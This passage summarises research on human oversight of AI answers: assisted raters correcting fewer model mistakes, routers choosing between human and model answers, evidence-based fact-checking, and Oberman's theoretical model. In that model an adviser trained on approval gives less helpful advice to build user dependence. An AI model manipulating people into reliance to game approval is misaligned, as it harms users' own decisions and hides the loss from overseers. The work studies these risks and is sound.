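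Two related methods have also had mixed results. CriticGPT, a model that criticises other models' output, improved individual people's judgments, but people using it did no better than the model alone. In debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge, which helps mainly when the debaters have information the judge lacks.

### Do assisted people correct the model's mistakes?

Shi and colleagues then ran their own test, collecting 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The items covered factual questions, reasoning, lies told by AI systems, and unsafe plans or sabotage by AI agents, and all had an answer key that the researchers considered reliable. Three raters judged each item under each condition, and the most common answer counted as the committee's.

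Without assistance, the committees were right on 62.5% of items, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's model Sonnet. They often made different mistakes:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A perfect chooser, which picks the right answer whenever either source has it, would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. Part of this potential comes from the choice of tasks, because Shi and colleagues included only datasets on which their screening model scored below 70%. But people added more than a second model did. On held-out items, a perfect chooser between Sonnet and Google's Gemini would score 74.9%, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for either model paired with people.

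Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of assistance. In one, raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into subtasks, filled in the answers where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater.

| | Three candidates (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy, all items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
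| Committee accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Perfect chooser | 78.0% → about 72.4% | 76.6% → about 71.4% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but assisted committees corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. (The assisted figures in the last row are calculated from the others.) This matters if the committees' answers become training labels. Sonnet is wrong on 347 of every 1,000 items. Unassisted committees would correctly label about 127 of those, but committees that saw Sonnet's candidate answers would correctly label only about 71. The missing corrections can be important. On a set of detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% without assistance to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

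Offering people alternatives did not make them much better at finding the right one. On the lie-detection items where Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, only 11% of the raters who chose a candidate picked the right one. The subtasks also often left people little to do. For example, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks on cultural knowledge questions.

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study and have no record that they assigned raters at random, so differences between the raters could explain part of the change. Each kind of assistance also used a different model, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the model. On two datasets, the assistants could not search the web but the comparison models could, so the model answers used in the table were not always the ones the raters saw.

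The researchers also found two errors in their data that had distorted the comparison. Some unassisted items had answers from about seven raters instead of three, which made unassisted committees look better. In one dataset, the software had discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because of their format, but almost none of the answers from people using subtasks. Correcting the second error removed most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on that dataset. The published figures include both corrections.

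### Choosing between the two answers

To benefit from people and models making different mistakes, a developer needs a router, which is a method for choosing whose answer to use. Shi and colleagues tried routers that picked the more confident source, used the human answer when the model's confidence was low, or predicted from both confidence scores whether each source was right. They tested these in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best router for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

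The confidence scores did not reliably indicate which answers were right. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73 for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, and agreement within the human committee had an AUC of only 0.64. Rescaling the scores made them better calibrated on average, but not necessarily better at identifying errors.

Shi and colleagues trained another router directly on joint records, which the deferral rule requires. The records covered 794 questions and showed whether individual raters and the model Qwen3.5-9B had each been right. The router used Qwen's internal representation of a question, taken before Qwen answered, to predict whether a person would do better than Qwen.

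| Task | Qwen | People | Trained router | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 40.3% | 39.9% | 44.1% | 56.7% |
| Lies by AI systems | 36.9% | 46.9% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| Preferred replies in conversations | 41.0% | 46.1% | 45.1% | 62.1% |
| When to treat groups differently | 48.3% | 37.9% | 44.8% | 65.5% |
| Cultural knowledge | 61.5% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 81.4% |
| Factual questions | 7.9% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
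| Unsafe plans | 76.9% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Sabotage by AI agents | 63.8% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 83.8% |

The router beat both sources on two tasks, by 3.8 and 0.8 points. On four others it scored the same as people alone, including on sabotage, where Qwen was better. Joint labels alone were therefore not enough for the router to beat both sources consistently. However, the training set was small, and a question may not contain enough information to predict who will answer it correctly. A larger dataset or a router that also uses the answers as input might do better.

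Written rules did not solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues gave a language model a list of the kinds of question that had favoured people in an earlier study and asked it to choose between people and the AI for each question. Its choices were about a point less accurate on average than using the AI for everything, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

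An earlier study had more success with a single task and a more informative confidence score. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It repeated this 50 times, and its confidence score was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common verdict.

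| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and unassisted people were right 71.3% of the time, so handing these sentences to people added 1.6 points. The routers in Shi and colleagues' study, by contrast, gained nothing on average. Showing people the evidence added another 2 points. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they reported results on, so both gains might be slightly smaller on new sentences.

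They also compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of raters for each. Showing raters only search results and selected quotations raised their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. These raters did not see the AI's verdict. When that verdict was right, the assistance raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

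Raters who saw the verdict with the AI's reasoning were right even more often when the AI was right, up to 86% of the time. But they did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also led to over-reliance. When people see evidence such as quotations, they can check it and reach a different conclusion from the AI's.

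In a later round, when the raters had more practice, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped with the uncertain sentences, and showing people the full output with verdicts and confidence made them significantly less accurate than giving them no help. Practice may also explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the evidence-assisted answers came from a later round than the unassisted ones, and earlier participants could take part again.

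Shi and colleagues did not test showing people evidence without a verdict, but they recommend trying it on cases where the model is confidently wrong. Jain and colleagues' system would never send those cases to a person.

### When approval rewards reliance

If developers train an adviser on people's approval, the adviser may also gain by making people rely on it more. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes this incentive with a mathematical model. Let ε be the share of a person's decisions that follow the advice. In each round the adviser can give its most helpful answer, which leaves ε unchanged, or a slightly less helpful message that encourages dependence. If reliance does not fade, the second option changes ε to

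ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is the strength of the effect. The adviser's reward is the person's approval, q + αε, where q depends on the quality of the message. Oberman assumes that people who already defer to an adviser question its answers less and rate them more highly. Encouraging dependence therefore costs some approval now, an amount c, and earns more in every later round.

In Oberman's worked case, α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, and each round counts 5% less than the one before. One such message in the first round raises ε from 0 to 0.01. In a session of n rounds, that adds

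0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹)

to the adviser's later reward. With 15 rounds the gain is 0.097, slightly less than the cost of 0.1, so the best policy is always to give the most helpful answer. With 16 rounds the gain is 0.102, and encouraging dependence pays. If the relationship had no end, Oberman's formulas imply that the adviser would do this for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice in about 47% of decisions.

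The person in this example would always choose a valuable task if left alone, but the advice directs them to an easier task that is worth nothing to them. Approval does not measure that loss. A safety check before launch would not reveal it either, because ε starts at zero and no single message does much harm.

The result is theoretical, and Oberman chose the numbers for illustration. The model also leaves out that people may learn from advice and use it to form better plans of their own. Capping ε would limit how much control a person could lose from then on, but the adviser could still gain by building reliance up to the cap. Limiting sessions to 15 rounds would remove the incentive in this example only if ε returned to zero before each session, and clearing the adviser's memory might not change the person's habits.
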